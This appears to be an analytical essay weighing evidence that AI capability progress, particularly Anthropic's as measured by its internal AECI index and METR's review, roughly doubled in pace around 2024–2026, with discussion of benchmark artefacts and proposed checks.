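Lewis treats WeirdML as a check on the theory. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no join between older and newer tests, and its slope is shallow. It shows no acceleration, as Lewis would predict, but its unusual setting and short run of early results could also explain the lack of acceleration.

Epoch AI's mathematics index accelerated too. It covers only mathematics, so a shift from knowledge to mathematics can't explain the acceleration. Lewis points out that MATH Level 5, the only benchmark in the index released before 2024, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. Lewis also thinks the acceleration looks smaller than ECI's, as one would expect if a smaller change in benchmark slopes had caused it.

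That last argument is weak. A slope 30% to 40% lower means that the newer mathematics tests are 1.4 to 1.7 times as steep as the older ones, which is about the same contrast as in ECI as a whole. If the change in slopes caused both bends, the bends should be about the same size. Lewis admits that this may be a case of seeing only what fits the theory.

The evidence favours a real acceleration in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but its size is uncertain. Lewis's explanation is a good reason not to count ECI and time horizons as two separate confirmations of a doubling.

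### How Anthropic built its own index

The claim about 2026 relies on a different index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks connect Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with ordinary ECI scores.

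To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the best setting of each Claude model that advanced Anthropic's own frontier, then fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, lists the results for three dividing points.

| Model at the break | AECI points per year before | AECI points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
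| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the later line covers only about two months, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Over such a short period, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope by about 6 points a year.

An error in Mythos Preview's score was quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it and few could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, although removing groups of benchmarks and models left the acceleration ratio fairly stable. It used the benchmarks its staff regularly followed, and noted that this was also a form of selection.

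Mythos Preview could also have been a one-off jump. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points above the trend up to Opus 4.6. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the same trend, within the margin of error.

Public benchmarks showed a smaller jump than AECI. *How good is Mythos?* finds that the model is a month or two ahead of trend on many high-quality tests, and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, where memorisation is a concern. The two comparisons use different trends, since AECI's covers only Anthropic's models, but the difference is consistent with Anthropic's warning about its choice of tests.

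### METR's assessment

METR staff spent more than eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. They had internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

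METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical error. METR judges overall that the rate of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

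That judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the broader statement that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

The most important scores may be those of models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models' scores alone could fit a jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included, and newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

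A jump could still account for part of the increase. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, fits the scores quite well. Arithmetic gives a similar result. A 1.9-fold increase means about 29 points a year instead of 15, and if 5.8 of those points came from a single jump, the remaining 23 would be about 1.5 times the old rate.

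### Were the older Claude models underrated?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR's possible explanations, as reported in Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Scores that are too low around October 2025 would make progress look slower before that date and faster after it, and both effects raise the ratio. At 15 points a year, AECI rises by about 24 points in the 19 months to October 2025, and at 29 points a year it rises by 29 in the next 12 months. If the October 2025 score was 4 points too low, the true gains were 28 and 25 points, and the acceleration was 1.4-fold. An error of 8.4 points would remove the acceleration.

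When Epoch AI revised ECI, its scores for o1-mini, o1 and o3 all moved by less than four points. METR also fitted its trend to several models, so an error in one model's score would matter less than it does in this calculation. But a single cause could have lowered several scores at once, for example if Anthropic tested its older models with weaker software.

Claude's particular strengths are less likely to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI scores suggest. If Anthropic's internal tests lean towards software, AECI will overstate Claude's general ability. But the software advantage has been consistent across most generations, so it would raise old and new scores alike. It would change the growth rate only if the share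 of software tests or the size of the advantage grew.

AECI can also miss progress. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, describes an internal system called Model 2 that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. But Model 2 did much better on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. The commentary suggests that Anthropic gave Model 2 less training in general skills because of its purpose.

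### When the leader changes

After METR published its assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running series of comments, gave another reason for the lower industry-wide figure. The 2024 acceleration in ECI came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic's change is visible in ordinary ECI, so it isn't just a product of the internal tests.

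On this account, Anthropic's acceleration was real, but it might have come from expanding reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The measured acceleration is about twofold relative to Anthropic's own past, but smaller relative to an industry that had already sped up. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, though it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

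A frontier can also accelerate when no company does. Suppose one company starts ten points ahead and gains 14 points a year, while another gains 24. After a year the second company takes the lead, and the frontier's pace rises from 14 to 24 points a year. The acceleration is real, but it comes from the change of leader, so it would be a mistake to look for something that made either company faster.

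AI companies' revenue shows the same effect without any benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at a fairly constant 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic at 10-fold. The combined growth rate rose as Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

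### What the redacted evidence could add

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

METR bases some of its conclusions on more than AECI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. This conclusion helps explain a real acceleration, but it does not show that AECI measures its size correctly.

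Researchers' productivity offers a rough check that doesn't rely on benchmarks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a required speedup of about 10-fold.

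Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to the 10-fold figure that Cotra considers very uncertain. In April, the average in a survey about Mythos Preview was about 4-fold, and Anthropic calculated then that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. The informal reports and survey answers are people's impressions of their own work. They make a large acceleration more believable but can't distinguish a 1.5-fold acceleration from a twofold one.

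That distinction matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small for any index of this kind to measure.

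### Other evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, gives some support for faster progress. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at 14 points a year the record would have been about 168. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead.

The choice of starting model changes the size of the measured acceleration. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, ECI rose at about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the trend. Starting instead from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155 in February 2026, it rose at about 25 points a year, or 1.8 times the trend. Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the trend, which makes progress after it look faster.

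Epoch AI found soon afterwards that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so the high score is probably not a quirk of one model. Both scores could still fall by a few points if Epoch AI has overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Time horizons provide only limited evidence of acceleration. Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues uses longer tasks, but its doubling time of 3.6 months falls between METR's earlier estimates for the trends since 2023 and since 2024.

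Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

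Google and Anthropic may both be right about their own models. But their indexes could also show a larger difference in progress than there is. An index with many tests on which models already score near the maximum would hide an acceleration, while one that kept adding tests in a company's strongest subjects would exaggerate it. Google has published too little about its index to show which tests it contains or how it weights them.

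### Checks that would settle more

The best check on the acceleration reported for 2024 would be to run models from 2022 to 2025 on individual questions from old and new benchmarks. Researchers could pick the harder questions from the old benchmarks and the easier ones from the new, then compare how quickly models improved on each group. Overall scores wouldn't allow this comparison, because the older models score close to zero on the new benchmarks and the newer models score close to full marks on the old ones.

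| Pace on reasoning questions | Pace on other questions | Likely explanation for the 2024 break |
|---|---|---|
| Fast before and after | Slow before and after | The index moved towards reasoning, and no skill sped up |
| Slow before, fast after | Slow before and after | A real but narrow acceleration, exaggerated by the new tests |
| Slow before, fast after | Slow before, fast after | A general acceleration |

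Running old models on the new reasoning questions would distinguish between the cases in the first two rows of the table. Progress on the older kind of question would be steady in both cases, so running only new models on unchanged old tasks could not distinguish between them.

Epoch AI could test the effect of slopes by refitting ECI using only benchmarks with similar slopes. If the 1.95-fold change shrank to about 1.5-fold, Lewis's account would explain roughly half of the acceleration. The refitted index would have wider margins of error because fewer benchmarks would link old and new models. METR already has a result for every task and could estimate separate trends for short and long tasks.

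Anthropic could do most of this for AECI by itself, because it still has its older models. Rerunning the Claude models from around October 2025 on its newest internal tests, with current software, would show whether their scores were 4 points too low. Refitting AECI with only the benchmarks it had in October 2025 would show how much of the 1.9-fold increase depends on benchmarks added later. The older benchmarks would probably understate recent progress, because recent models would score near the maximum on most of them, but any acceleration that still appeared would be hard to attribute to the newer ones. Anthropic could publish the resulting ratios without revealing any test questions.
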